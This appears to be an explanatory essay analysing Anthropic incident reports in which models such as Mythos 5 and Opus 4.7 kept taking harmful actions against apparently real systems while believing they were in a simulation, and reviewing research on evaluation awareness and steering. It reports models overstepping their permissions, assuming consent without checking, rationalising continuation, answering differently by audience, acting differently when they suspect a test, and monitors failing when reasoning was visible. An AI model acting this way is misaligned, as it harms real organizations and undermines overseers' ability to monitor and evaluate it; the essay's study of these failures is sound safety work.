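The observer has to ask about the right belief, as the case of Opus 4.7 shows. It already believed that the company was real, so more evidence of this changed nothing. Its false belief was about permission. It assumed that the company had agreed to take part, and hardly tried to check. When Anthropic's researchers asked whether it had permission, it answered yes 75 per cent of the time, but when they asked who had given permission, it always acknowledged that nobody had.

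The results for Mythos 5 seem contradictory. When there were signs that the target was real, the model wrote that it might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it carried on just as often, which favours the value explanation. The belief explanation is supported by a second result: a plain statement that the target was real stopped the model from continuing by the same route, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

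Both results make sense if the model was willing to risk harm but not to cause it for certain. Suppose finishing the task has a value of 6 to a model and harming a real organization has a value of −10. The model should continue as long as it puts the chance that the target is real below 60 per cent. Raising that chance from 5 to 50 per cent would not change its behaviour, but raising it to 100 per cent would make the model stop. Such a model has a false belief, but it also gives harm too little weight, because someone more careful would stop at a much lower probability.

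### Beliefs that bend towards the task

That calculation treats the model's belief as independent of what it wants, as decision theory does. But Anthropic's findings suggest that the task influenced the belief. Separate copies of Mythos 5, judging each piece of evidence on its own, concluded that 79 per cent came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly described incoming evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions.

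This comparison exaggerates the bias, because the model in the incident had been told that it had no internet access and had good reason to believe it at first. But enough contrary evidence should overturn even a strong initial belief. Someone who is 99 per cent sure of being in a simulation, then sees seven independent signs that are each twice as likely on the real internet, should conclude that the internet is probably real. Mythos 5 moved in the other direction. When researchers interrupted the replayed record to ask whether its actions might affect real systems, it acknowledged the possibility up to 88 per cent of the time just after it had committed to its plan, but only about 15 per cent some 180 actions later.

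Its answers also depended on who would read them. It admitted possible harm in 13 per cent of ordinary answers and in 27 per cent of those the researchers described as private notes. When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it went back to saying it was certain the situation was a simulation in 56 per cent of cases, and stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent. Anthropic found no evidence that it was deliberately lying.

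The research model was more open to correction. It tested whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and later stopped when it recognized a real company's name. Replays from that point suggest that it stopped partly by luck. But when the researchers changed its instructions to let it abandon an impossible task without penalty, it always gave up soon after losing its original target. The early version of Opus 4.6 involved in the fourth incident had tried to give up eight times, but the command didn't work, so finishing the task was probably not its overriding goal.

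Some of the behaviour may reflect neither beliefs nor values. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40 per cent if three of its own turns came in between. The facts and the task did not change during those turns, so this looks like a fault in the planner, which kept the model doing whatever it had just been doing.

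Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity, including with a tool that translates it into a paragraph of ordinary English. Mythos 5 explicitly described its surroundings as simulated in 234 actions, but in 44 of these the tool's description indicated that the surroundings were real. This could mean that the model had doubts it did not write down. But the tool's descriptions sometimes contain made-up details, and the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool would describe a genuine simulation as real. In some of the model's answers, the tool also found signs of "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this may simply describe the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing. Armstrong's problem of labels arises here too, and Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence.

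A program that relied on the models' stated beliefs would have missed the worst incident. When one of Anthropic's monitoring systems could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the reasoning led the system to conclude that nothing was real. When the researchers hid the reasoning, the system flagged about half of them.

### Changing a model's belief that it is in a test

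Anthropic then built simulated versions of the incidents to compare models. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model appeared to believe, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. Unless researchers can change that belief, such a test can't show what the model would do if it thought the harm was real.

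Other researchers had already looked for this belief inside models. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from prompts that resembled ordinary use, based on the internal activity of Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. This shows that the model's internal activity contains the information, but not that the model acts on it.

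Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, tested whether changing a model's internal activity would change its behaviour. They trained a model to add type hints, which are optional notes in code, more often in tests than in ordinary use. They then added a fixed pattern to its internal activity while it worked. The model behaved as if it were in ordinary use, even when the prompt contained a cue it had learned to associate with tests.

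This is closer to changing a belief while leaving values alone than anything an observer can do with Alice. The researchers also knew what the model should do in each case, because they had trained it. With a model whose values are unknown, the added pattern might change more than the belief. If it also made the model more reckless, the observer would see harmful behaviour and wrongly conclude that the model had been hiding it during tests. The observer can check for this by adding the same pattern in situations the model already believes are real, where changing only the belief should make little difference.
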